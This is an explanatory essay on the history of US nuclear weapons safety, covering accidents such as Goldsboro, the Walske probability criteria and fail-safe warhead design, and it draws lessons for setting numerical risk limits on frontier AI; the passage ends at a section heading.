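# What nuclear weapons safety teaches about managing rare catastrophic risks, including those of AI

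## What can go wrong with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons safety is the branch of engineering and military practice that tries to keep nuclear weapons from exploding unless a legitimate authority orders it. The first recorded US accident was in February 1950, when the crew of a failing B-36 bomber dropped an atomic bomb into the Pacific off British Columbia and bailed out. In the many accidents that followed, bombers carrying hydrogen bombs broke up in the air, burned on runways and collided with refueling tankers, and one missile blew up in its silo with the warhead on top. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of US warheads as complete systems. His paper *One in a Million, Given the Accident* starts from the fact that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authority.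 People still disagree about how much of this record is due to skill and how much to luck.

### Three kinds of failure

An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered, caused by an accident or malfunction. For example, a plane carrying a weapon could crash, and stray current could reach the detonators. The term does not cover a blast of the weapon's conventional explosive alone, even if it scatters plutonium over a village.

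Unauthorised use occurs when someone deliberately sets off a weapon they have no right to fire. This could be an officer acting alone, a thief, or a soldier of the allied country that hosts the weapon. Sandia engineers discussed this danger in a 1961 report, when allied troops were about to start training on American weapons. The report has since been published by the National Security Archive (2022), an institute at George Washington University that collects government papers.

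A false warning can start a nuclear war even if every weapon works properly and everyone follows orders. Sensors or computers indicate an attack that is not under way, leaders believe the warning, and they issue a valid launch order. Locks on the weapons do not prevent this, because the mistaken leaders hold the codes.

An accidental nuclear explosion could lead to a second failure if people mistook it for the start of a surprise nuclear war. Carl Carlson, a young Sandia physicist, warned of this mistake in a 1959 safety study he apparently drafted, which appears in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

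### The parts that matter, and the sealed pit

A nuclear weapon has a pit of uranium or plutonium at its centre, surrounded by a shell of conventional high explosive. The whole shell has to go off at almost the same instant to squeeze the pit from every side and cause a nuclear explosion. The firing electronics (batteries, timers, switches and capacitors) send a pulse to all the detonators at once. In a hydrogen bomb, the energy from this first stage sets off a second.

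An accident with a nuclear weapon can go wrong in two ways. A fire or crash may set off the conventional explosive at one spot. This squeezes the nuclear core unevenly and usually causes an ordinary blast that scatters nuclear material, though the historian of science Wellerstein (2013) notes in *The final switch* that some American designs ran a real risk of a nuclear yield even then. Alternatively, current may get through the firing electronics and fire every detonator together, so that the weapon explodes at full power. People who say that such weapons are very hard to set off by accident usually have the first kind of accident in mind.

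Until the late 1950s, keeping the nuclear material out of the bomb protected against both. The material travelled as a separate capsule in a container called a birdcage, and the crew inserted the capsule during the flight. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes several early accidents in which the explosive went off with no capsule in place, and no radioactive material spread. R. N. Brodie's 1987 history of the safety programme, written for Sandia, called the protection "visible and almost absolute".

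However, somebody had to keep track of the capsules, they exposed workers to radiation, and inserting one in mid-air was risky. On a ballistic missile, nobody is aboard to insert one. So the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, which keep the nuclear material inside at all times. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* dates the first sealed-pit version of the Mark 39 hydrogen bomb to March 1957.

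These weapons were ready at once, but now only a set of switches kept a stored bomb from exploding. On many bombs, a small motor turned the main one, the ready/safe switch, whenever it received a 28-volt signal from the aircraft. According to Weaver, this could happen unintentionally if loose wires touched, or if a crewman bumped the control or played with it out of boredom.

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the controls reduced the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation to a "negligible factor", and a few months later an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability approached zero. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that a crash would set off a weapon's conventional explosive and spread plutonium, as happened at Palomares, Spain, in 1966.

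### Always and never

If switches are the protection, why not add a dozen more? Because the military wants a weapon that always works when properly ordered and never works otherwise, and the two demands pull against each other. This is the always/never problem; the political scientist Peter Feaver coined the phrase. Every barrier that has to open before the weapon can fire is also a part that may stick. Suppose a designer puts five switches in the firing line and each closes on command 99 times in 100. About one weapon in twenty is then a dud before anything else goes wrong. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any chain of parts that must all work.)

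The armed services recognized that safety measures could make weapons less reliable. In the late 1950s, Sandia engineers proposed adding a switch to missile warheads that would close only when it sensed flight conditions, such as the acceleration of a launch. According to Weaver, the Army objected that another switch would reduce reliability. General Thomas Power, whose Strategic Air Command flew the nuclear bombers, wrote in 1959 of finding "a point of balance" between safety and the need for reliability and quick reaction. Carlson, at the laboratory, also accepted that useful weapons could not be absolutely safe, but he and Power disagreed about where the balance should lie.

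Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the bomber force's accidents, thought politicians had asked the military commands to do the impossible. He concludes that the commands did worse than the public knew, though better than anyone had reason to expect, in a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993) reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

### The accidents on record

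The US Defense Department acknowledges 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. Its definition includes fires, lost weapons, contamination and non-nuclear explosions, as well as anything worse. A reader's version of the list, posted under Wellerstein's article, consists mostly of aircraft accidents and has only one entry after 1968. In January 1968, a B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the next day the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. The reduction in armed flights probably explains most of the decline in accidents after that.

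The official count of thirty-two accidents is best read as a minimum. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Nuclear Mishap (F-70)* (2023) puts the number of similar accidents at up to forty. *The Broken Arrow Project*, an online history, repeats a *Newsweek* report that President Kennedy heard of more than sixty in his first days in office. The counts differ partly because of definitions, since a bomb that slips from a hoist in a depot may be recorded as an "incident" rather than an accident. The same reader adds more than two dozen such incidents missing from the official list, in which weapons were dropped, flooded or struck by lightning.

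On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, on the Spanish coast, and four hydrogen bombs fell. According to Weaver, the conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact (the National Security Archive says three) and contaminated the area with plutonium. American crews shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and searchers did not recover the bomb that fell into the sea until April.

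In September 1980, a repairman working on a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell about seventy feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later, fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and injuring others. Searchers found the warhead intact.

### Goldsboro, 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert was trying to return to its base in North Carolina with two Mark 39 bombs of about 3.8 megatons each. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) compares one of them to 260 Hiroshima bombs. A leak in the right wing had drained 37,000 pounds of fuel within minutes. The pilots lost control on the approach, the commander ordered the crew out, and five of the eight men survived. As the aircraft broke up, both bombs fell over farmland near Goldsboro.

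In a deliberate attack, the crew would pull safing pins out of the bomb with a lanyard and send a 28-volt signal to turn its arm/safe switch (called the ready/safe switch on the Mark 39) to "arm". The drop itself would then trigger the remaining steps. The table compares this sequence with what investigators found in the two bombs.

| Step in a deliberate drop | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pins and arming rods come out; a generator starts the low-voltage battery and a timer | Happened | Happened |
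| Parachute opens | Opened | Failed |
| Pressure switch closes after a long enough fall | Closed | Closed in part |
| Timer runs 42 seconds, then starts the high-voltage battery | Ran its full length; battery live | Ran 12 to 15 seconds; battery dead |
| Arm/safe switch, on "arm", lets the firing capacitors charge | On "safe"; no charge | Not electrically armed; no charge |
| Contacts in the nose crush on hitting the ground | Crushed | Crushed |

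The pins were supposed to guard against this kind of accident because they came out only when pulled sideways, but the twisting bomb bay pulled them that way. Bomb 1 then went through the remaining steps, because any bomb that falls out of a wreck leaves its rack, drops through thickening air and hits the ground. It came down by parachute and stood upright in a field with its nose 18 inches deep in the soil. Sandia's analysts concluded within weeks that the arm/safe switch had prevented a detonation.

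Accounts differ on how many safety devices the bomb had. Weaver and Hansen count four, of which the accident defeated three; older accounts say five of six. The exact number matters less than it seems. Mark Gubrud, commenting under Wellerstein's article, observes that the pressure and impact switches worked as designed and were never protection against a mid-air break-up. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards that people had counted as independent, and Goldsboro is close to a textbook case.

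Bomb 2 was less dangerous than it first appeared. It sank into a swampy field, and when the disposal team dug out its arm/safe switch after three days, the indicator pointed to "arm". Laboratory examination showed that the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the contacts behind it, so the switch could not pass current. The high-voltage battery had also never started. Brodie's history seems to be wrong that this bomb's explosive went off on impact. According to Hansen, the Pentagon official who first reported such a blast to Congress corrected himself two days later. The bomb's second stage is still buried at an estimated depth of 180 feet, and the Air Force bought the right to forbid digging at the site.

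In October 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised a weapon safety department at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a secret memo titled *Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb*. He corrected a popular account that had overstated the bombs' power, but agreed with its main point that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft could have turned that switch, and he judged this model of the Mark 39 not safe enough for airborne alert. The public learned of the memo in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

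Not everyone accepts Jones's reading. A specialist blog quoted in the forum thread *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961* rejects the claim that the bomb was one step from exploding. Two crew members had to apply aircraft power at a set voltage and for a set time before the switch would turn. Joel Dobson, who wrote a book on the crash, says that every safety device worked as designed. Gubrud makes a reasonable guess from a photograph that the switch needed a series of pulses, which a random short would seldom reproduce.

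The history of the hardware counts against the sceptics. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, engineers mention some thirty incidents in which a ready/safe switch operated inadvertently. A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 carrying Mark 39s crashed in California. Its bombs had an improved switch, which the two at Goldsboro had not yet received, and it was set to "safe". The low-voltage battery in one bomb still came on, and investigators thought a short had probably carried current around the switch. So crashes do produce stray currents in the wrong places. But thirty incidents may be few against all the hours such switches spent in service, as Gubrud points out, and no one has measured how often a break-up would send the right signal down the right wire. "One switch away" is therefore a fair description of the circuit, but nobody knows how likely a detonation was.

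Robert McNamara had become Secretary of Defense only days before the North Carolina crash. In January 1963, he told a meeting that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion there, and in an earlier crash in Texas, through "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

### Other countries

McNamara added at the same meeting that the Soviets were probably spending less than the Americans on preventing an accidental launch. This was a guess, and outsiders still know little more. The detailed record is American because American researchers have spent decades getting documents out of their government, and nothing comparable exists for most of the other eight nuclear-armed states. Occasionally an event becomes public, as when India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan in March 2022. That accident was not nuclear, but both countries have nuclear weapons. Studies in the 1990s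 favoured informal exchanges on safety among the five recognised nuclear powers, and Weaver would like more of these, particularly with newer nuclear states such as India and Pakistan. The claim that no weapon anywhere has caused an accidental nuclear explosion is still fairly solid, because one would be hard to hide, but a burned or dropped bomb is much easier to conceal, so nobody can say how many close calls there have been.

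People who worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, study this history because they face a similar problem. They want to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened, so they can't estimate its rate from past failures. The systems' owners also want to keep them available and useful, so every restriction involves a tradeoff. Nuclear engineers worked under both conditions for decades and recorded many of their mistakes. The rough counterparts of the three failures are an AI system doing serious damage that nobody asked for, someone stealing or misusing one, and officials acting on a false alarm that an AI system has raised. A developer who relies on several safeguards at once also has reason to ask, as the Goldsboro investigators had to, how many of them a single bad event would disable.

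## Setting a numerical limit on accidental detonation

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before there were nuclear weapons that could detonate by accident, physicists worried that a single test might destroy the world. In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the wartime bomb project, recalls how the question came up. At Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into oxygen and carbon and release energy. Teller wondered whether that energy would set off more collisions until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

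Teller, Emil Konopinski and a third physicist later worked the problem out in more detail. A fire of this kind spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from its reactions than it loses. They concluded that losses to radiation always outweigh the gains, according to the summary of their 1946 report reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Reaching the necessary temperature would also take a far bigger bomb than any then planned. Where they did not know how readily nitrogen reacts, they assumed the most dangerous case. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

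An argument like this gives a safety margin, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, but not a probability. A probability appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at "slightly less" than one in three million. Other accounts give three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance whatever of igniting the air.

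Neither version of the figure comes with a calculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it. By 1945 the main remaining risk was that the physicists had made a mistake, and they could not calculate the chance of that from their equations. "Slightly less than" is an odd way to report an estimate. It sounds more like Compton was comparing a result with a limit he had already chosen. If he did choose one, it may have been the first numerical limit on the probability of a nuclear catastrophe.

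### What the public would accept

In 1955 the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Developments tried to work out how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. The study has not surfaced, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military agency, reused its figures in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), which Eric Schlosser obtained decades later.

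The Army's analysts assigned each major American disaster of the previous fifty years an equivalent explosive yield, based on the deaths and damage it caused. They then plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred. Because the country had survived them, the analysts inferred that it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. They proposed roughly that rate as the limit for wartime and a tenth of it for peacetime. The last column below shows what the peacetime limits would mean over a decade.

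| Yield of the weapon | Peacetime limit per year, all weapons of that yield | Chance of no accident in ten years at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 99.95% |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 1 in 3,300 | 99.7% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 98% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 92% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 61% |

Weaver gives the limits as 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. Those limits are in the first and fifth rows of the original table, which sorted weapons by yield, so Weaver's labels are less precise. The Goldsboro bombs had a yield of 3.8 megatons, which put them in the second row.

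The 1957 report contains little of the underlying arithmetic, so Hellman, a Stanford engineer, reconstructed it in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. The reconstruction starts from the rule that the radius of destruction grows as the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows as the yield to the power of two-thirds. A bomb with a tenth of the yield does about 1/4.64 of the damage, so planners could allow it to detonate accidentally 4.64 times as often. The steps in the table are close to this factor.

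Hellman had more trouble with the top row. If natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, and accidental explosions may kill as many, then a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies a bomb that kills 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. He suspected sloppy work. However, the peacetime limits were only a tenth of the disaster rate, which lowers the implied toll to about 5 million. That is still huge for one accident, but it isn't absurd for a bomb of more than 10 megatons near a large city.

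The reasoning about the public is weaker than the arithmetic. The 1957 report acknowledges that people treat an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas after a nuclear accident they would blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists, and might force the government to curtail the weapons programme. The report uses the Army's figures anyway, because nobody had published anything more complete.

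Designers needed a limit for a single weapon, so the next step was to divide the national limit among the stockpile:

p = aL / N

Here p is the allowed probability per weapon over its lifetime, a is the allowed number of accidents per year, L is the weapon's life in years and N is the number of weapons of that yield. The government still withholds the stockpile numbers, but if there were 5,000 weapons in the second row, each with a life of ten years, p would be 0.00005 × 10 / 5,000, or 1 in 10 million. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project recommended the same figure as a design goal for every weapon, covering all causes, including human error and sabotage.

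If meeting the goal would make a weapon "militarily unusable," designers could use looser limits. For weapons ready for use, such as those loaded on aircraft, these were 1 in 50,000 for yields above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 for lower yields. These limits favored the "always" side of the always/never problem, allowing a risk of accidental detonation at least 200 times higher than the goal did.

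Weaver also repeats a more alarming result, that loading the weapons onto planes would create a one-in-five chance per decade of a hydrogen bomb going off, and make it certain that an atomic bomb would. In the declassified report, the one-in-five chance appears to be for much smaller weapons, of 10 to 100 kilotons, and the certainty for weapons of less than 1 kiloton. For bombs above 10 megatons, the corresponding chance was about one in a thousand. The calculations assume that every weapon was exactly as likely to detonate as a proposed limit allowed, so they don't estimate the actual danger. The analyst tightened the limits for the smallest weapons after seeing these odds.

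### One in a million of what?

The 1957 analyst also compared the safety requirements that the services had written for new weapons since January 1956. For a warhead in storage, one specification allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of premature detonation, another 1 in 200,000 and a third 1 in a million, with no explanation for the differences. Many of the requirements excluded human error, which the analyst guessed was about ten times as likely as component failure to cause a detonation. Only Sandia estimated how weapons would perform, using component statistics, circuit design and some intuition. People generally quoted its figure for component failure as if it were the weapon's whole risk.

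By the late 1960s, according to Weaver, agencies disagreed about what the numbers referred to. A stated probability could apply to one weapon or to all of them, and to one year or a weapon's lifetime. Some agencies assumed an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident in the calculation.

These differences are so large that officials could agree on "one in a million" and still mean very different limits. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If the limit applies per weapon per year, it allows a 3 per cent chance of an accidental detonation somewhere in the stockpile every year. If it applies to the whole stockpile over a ten-year life, the allowed risk is 300,000 times smaller. How the limit treats accidents matters almost as much. If one weapon in a thousand ends up in a crash or fire, a limit of one in a million per lifetime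 would let one in every thousand of those weapons explode.

### The Walske criteria

In March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, the assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy, sent the Atomic Energy Commission a letter that fixed the definitions. Wolfgang quotes its two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

- In normal environments, it must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
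- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.

Normal environments are the conditions of storage and operation in which the designers expect the weapon to stay fully reliable. Abnormal environments are conditions such as fire, a crash or lightning, in which the weapon need not work but must stay safe. Both limits apply until the weapon receives its prearm signal, an early step in a deliberate firing. In Walske's letter, this signal was the warhead's acceleration at launch.

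The wording removed most of the ambiguity. Both limits applied to a single weapon. The first covered the weapon's lifetime, so nobody could quote it as an annual figure. The second assumed that an accident had happened, so arguing that crashes were rare could not help to meet it.

Walske also required every weapon to be one-point safe, meaning that if the conventional explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT equivalent must be less than one in a million. The rule covers the uneven compression that a crash or fire can cause. Whether a weapon meets it depends on the design of the pit and the explosive around it, and good switches in the firing electronics cannot make up for a bad design. The standard was much stricter than one of the 1957 specifications, which had required only a 99 per cent chance of no nuclear contribution if something other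 than the intended fuzing system set off the weapon.

The total risk these limits allow is roughly the sum of the individual probabilities, because each is so small. Thirty thousand weapons at one in a billion each add up to about 3 in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The 32 acknowledged accidents at one in a million each add up to about the same, for a total of about 6 in 100,000. The two contributions are about equal because the limit for accidents is a thousand times looser but applies to far fewer weapons.

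The second sum depends on what counts as an accident. Several of the 32 involved more than one weapon, and Palomares and Thule involved four each. A study commissioned by Sandia found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant accidents or incidents by March 1968. Counting each of those weapons as an exposure would make the total about 1 in 800. Most of the incidents were probably much milder than a crash, so this is an upper estimate. Both sums assume that the weapons met the limits, but nearly all of the 32 accidents happened before the limits existed.

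### What a limit can do

Walske did not tell the engineers how to meet his limits, and he expected that meeting them would add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon. He was wrong about that, but the limits changed the designers' job. Under the new rule, a switch that failed in one crash out of ten thousand was a hundred times too unreliable to be a weapon's only protection, so engineers had to combine it with other, independent barriers.

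A limit also helps to settle arguments. An officer who objected to an extra switch in the 1950s could answer that existing weapons were safe enough, and the engineers had no agreed standard for judging that claim until the Walske criteria set one in 1968. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia, writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* that the weapons laboratories still check compliance with the criteria in their annual assessments.

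Setting a limit doesn't show that a weapon meets it. By the usual statistical rule, an engineer would need about three million realistic crash tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in a million. Wolfgang's estimate of the parts needed is lower, in the tens or hundreds of thousands, but that is still more than the laboratories would ever build. According to Hruby, Sandia tests about 13 weapons of each type per year, which gives 90 per cent confidence of finding, within two years, any defect that affects a tenth of the weapons. These tests can catch a bad batch of parts, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a weapon meets a limit of one in a billion.

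Sandia's new safety department concluded soon after 1968 that far too few weapons had been in accidents to calculate the probability of a detonation from accident records. A few dozen crashes without a detonation cannot confirm a rate as low as one in a million. William Stevens, who worked on weapons safety and control for some thirty years, wrote in a history published by the National Security Archive that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

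The 1957 goal was a hundred times looser than Walske's 1968 limit for normal environments, but it covered all causes. Walske's limits cover only malfunctions of the weapon's own components, so unauthorised use and launches ordered on a false warning do not count against them. Quoting "one in a billion" as the risk of a nuclear catastrophe would therefore repeat the mistake that people had made with Sandia's component figures.

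### Limits for AI

In 2026 the leading AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has levels called High and Critical for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If tests show that a model has reached one of these levels, the company is supposed to have certain safeguards in place before release or, for Critical, during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable policies. In these policies, the companies generally do not state how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept.

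The Army's table links capability to probability by assigning a smaller allowed probability to a weapon with a larger yield. The AI policies use something like yield, a measure of capability, but they list safeguards where the Army put a probability. The advantage is that a company can test a model's abilities before release and can't test for a one-in-a-million event. However, two companies whose models cross the same threshold can adopt safeguards of very different quality and both claim to have followed their policies.

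*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of AI disaster. Developers would have to prove that they are below these limits, just as the builder of a nuclear reactor has to prove that the reactor is safe. The evidence would include tests of a model's behaviour, study of its internal workings, the way it was trained, and the company's security and emergency planning. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

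They stress that the figures are only examples. Even so, the examples lack a unit, the same defect Walske had to correct. One in 100,000 per year is a much stricter limit than one in 100,000 per model, and if ten developers each stay just below the limit, the public faces ten times the risk. The level is also open to question. If losing control meant the death of all eight billion people, a one in 100,000 chance of it would mean 80,000 expected deaths, far more than natural disasters cause in the United States in a typical year.

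The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI. Tegmark's estimate was about 90 per cent. He and his colleagues had studied games in which weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones, but estimating the probability of losing control from such games takes many further assumptions. Compton's figure is also hard to assess, because little is known about its origin.

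The most specific proposal, for AI in nuclear command, comes from *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024). Saltini and Pan argue that a promise to keep humans in control does not limit the probability of a mistaken launch, because the humans may trust a faulty system. They suggest that states agree to cap the probability of an accidental launch at a figure such as 1 in 10 million per year, and that each state decide how to meet the cap. Civil nuclear regulators also use numerical limits. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

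To check a design against the cap, Saltini and Pan would use probabilistic risk assessment, a method that reactor engineers developed in the 1970s. An analyst starts with something going wrong, maps the ways it could lead to disaster and multiplies the probabilities along each path. To take invented figures, suppose that an AI system falsely reports an attack once a year. Automatic checks miss one such error in 100, operators then miss one in 100 of the rest, and leaders order a launch on one in 1,000 of the warnings that reach them. The result is 1 in 10 million per year, exactly at the cap. But safeguards can be less independent than they look, as at Goldsboro. If the operators relax because the automatic checks have already passed the warning, and miss half of the errors, the risk is fifty times higher.

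There is no agreed method for producing these numbers for AI. Engineers can look up how often a valve fails, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a new AI model will report a nonexistent threat in a crisis it has never encountered. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that risk assessment handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with any confidence. They argue that the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

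The nuclear history gives this reply some support. Walske also set limits that nobody could measure, and they did a lot of good. But his engineers could design hardware to meet those limits, and could burn a switch to learn how it behaves in a fire. An AI developer who has to keep the probability of losing control below 1 in 100,000 has no equally clear place to start, and a made-up figure could be worse than none if people treat it as a measurement. For now, regulators might learn more from how a developer calculates the figure than from the figure itself, because a developer who has to write down every step between a failure and a disaster must also admit which of the probabilities are guesses.

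## Designing warheads that fail safe

In the 1950s, before Walske set his limits, engineers relied mainly on distance to keep weapons safe. Safety switches held electrical contacts apart with an air gap, and designers left wide spaces between the tracks on a circuit board and kept critical cables away from one another. Analysts then calculated the chance of an accidental detonation from guesses about how these parts would behave. They relied partly on the damage from an accident to prevent a detonation, assuming that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. The calculations grew into large tables of probabilities and elaborate computer models. But some of the assumptions had no technical basis, as two Sandia engineers, Plummer and Greenwood (1998), point out in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*.

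### Burning the parts

Sandia's new safety department began testing weapon parts in the late 1960s, and the results shocked even its own engineers, according to Weaver. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Circuit boards could melt and form new connections, and a knock or a stray signal could force a switch closed. Donnell (2011) adds in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that electricity already in the weapon system could travel through the damage to the circuits that charge the weapon for firing. The department displayed the ruined parts in a "burned board room" for Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials. Fifty years later, engineers still taught the subject with a tutorial called the "Burned Board" briefing, according to the abstract of *Nuclear Weapon Safety*.

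Designers can't test every part against every accident because there are too many possible accidents. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire with five nuclear weapons on board. The weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination that Wolfgang notes their designers had not anticipated. Donnell recommends assuming that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, in the worst possible order. Even if each of those four hazards occurs at most once, they can occur in 64 sequences, not counting differences in how hot the fire was or which side of the weapon it reached first.

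So the designers began their analysis with the explosive rather than the accident. An accidental nuclear explosion has to begin with energy reaching the explosive, and there are only a few routes. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) calls these routes doors. Energy comes in by the front door if a power source inside the weapon fires the detonators, by the side door if something else fires them, and by the back door if the explosive goes off without the detonators. The analyst asks what could set off the bare explosive around the nuclear material, then adds one component at a time and repeats the question until the weapon is complete. A new kind of crash may deliver energy in a new way, but the energy will probably still enter by one of these doors.

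This work led to Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). Donnell defines its aim as keeping dangerous energy away from the vital parts until the weapon can no longer work. This definition isn't limited to particular accidents, such as fires or crashes, so a design can satisfy it even in an accident nobody has imagined.

### Isolation and incompatibility

Isolation means putting the parts needed for a detonation, such as the detonators and the firing electronics, behind a barrier. The space inside is called the exclusion region. Part of the barrier is a metal enclosure that works as a Faraday cage, so electric current flows around the outside and very little gets in.

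Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless. The barrier therefore needs a gate. In ENDS, the gate is a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch built to keep blocking energy in an accident.

At Goldsboro, 28 volts could turn the safety switch, and the bomber's own power supply was 28 volts. Under the principle of incompatibility, a safety switch should respond only to a signal that accidents do not produce. For the same reason, Wolfgang warns designers against using 440-volt three-phase power, which is a common commercial supply. Donnell points out that every barrier leaks a little, so the parts inside must also be unable to fire on whatever energy leaks in.

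A strong link opens only when it receives a unique signal. According to *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, the signal is meant to convey unambiguously that someone intends the weapon to detonate. Inside the link, two small motors or solenoids move a mechanism. Ordinary current can run either one, but the mechanism advances only if they act in the right order, often through 24 steps. On most strong links, one wrong step locks the mechanism, and no later signal can open or reset it.

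Twenty-four steps with two choices each give 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible patterns, so random pulses would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching in a single try. Accidents don't usually produce random pulses, because a damaged wire is more likely to deliver a steady voltage or a regular rhythm. Engineers therefore analyse each pattern to make sure it doesn't resemble any naturally occurring signal. Plummer and Greenwood put the chance of an accidental match at far less than one in a million. Allowing only one try matters as much as the length of the pattern, because a loose contact can keep sending pulses for as long as the power lasts. The lock makes the always/never problem a little worse, since one garbled signal can turn a working weapon into a dud.

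None of this would help if the weapon already held the signal's pattern, because a fault might then release it. The signal generator therefore sits outside the weapon, as the Nuclear Weapon Archive explains, and according to Weaver, nothing in the weapon stores the signal until the crew deliberately arms it. To check a design, Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, suggests asking which parts of the system would need to change if the signal changed. Any such part may already contain some of the signal.

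### One weapon in a fuel fire

No barrier can withstand every accident. Fires of jet fuel or rocket propellant, which are among the most common, can weaken or melt even exotic alloys. The third principle, inoperability, is therefore to make sure that a vital part, called the weak link, fails permanently before the barriers do. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, and designers make it from materials with a low melting point. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a sprinkler head, which has to give way long before the steel around it does.

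Wolfgang also imagines an accident in which a truck carrying a warhead crashes and brings down a power line. The warhead has three switches in its firing line. The crash damages the first, an ordinary internal safety switch, so that current can get past it. The other two are strong links with different patterns. The power line supplies plenty of voltage but not the right sequence of pulses, so both still block the current. At this point the capacitor behind them still works, and only the two strong links keep the weapon safe.

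If the fuel of a truck carrying a warhead catches fire, insulation chars and solder melts outside the warhead's protective barrier, and current can flow along unpredictable paths. This does not matter while the barrier holds. As the heat moves inward, it melts the capacitor, so the weapon can no longer store the energy it needs to fire. The strong links soften later, and one might let current through, but the capacitor can no longer be charged. Engineers call this the thermal race, in which the weak link, here the capacitor, must always fail before the strong links do.

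A fire like this is a common-cause failure because it can defeat both strong links, and the weak link is there to make that failure harmless. This protection depends on the layout of the parts. In the first generation of strong links, which date from the 1970s, the capacitor was not always close to the switches, and Plummer and Greenwood concede that a local hot spot could have damaged a strong link before the capacitor failed. A later design from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory avoided this problem by using one small pellet of explosive as both strong link and weak link. In storage the pellet sits out of line, so the detonator cannot set off the main charge, and in a fire the pellet is the part that fails. The designers of another later strong link worried that a high voltage might jump across open electrical contacts, so they replaced the contacts with two halves of a transformer,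 which pass energy only when the mechanism moves pieces of magnetic material between them.

### The explosive and the pit

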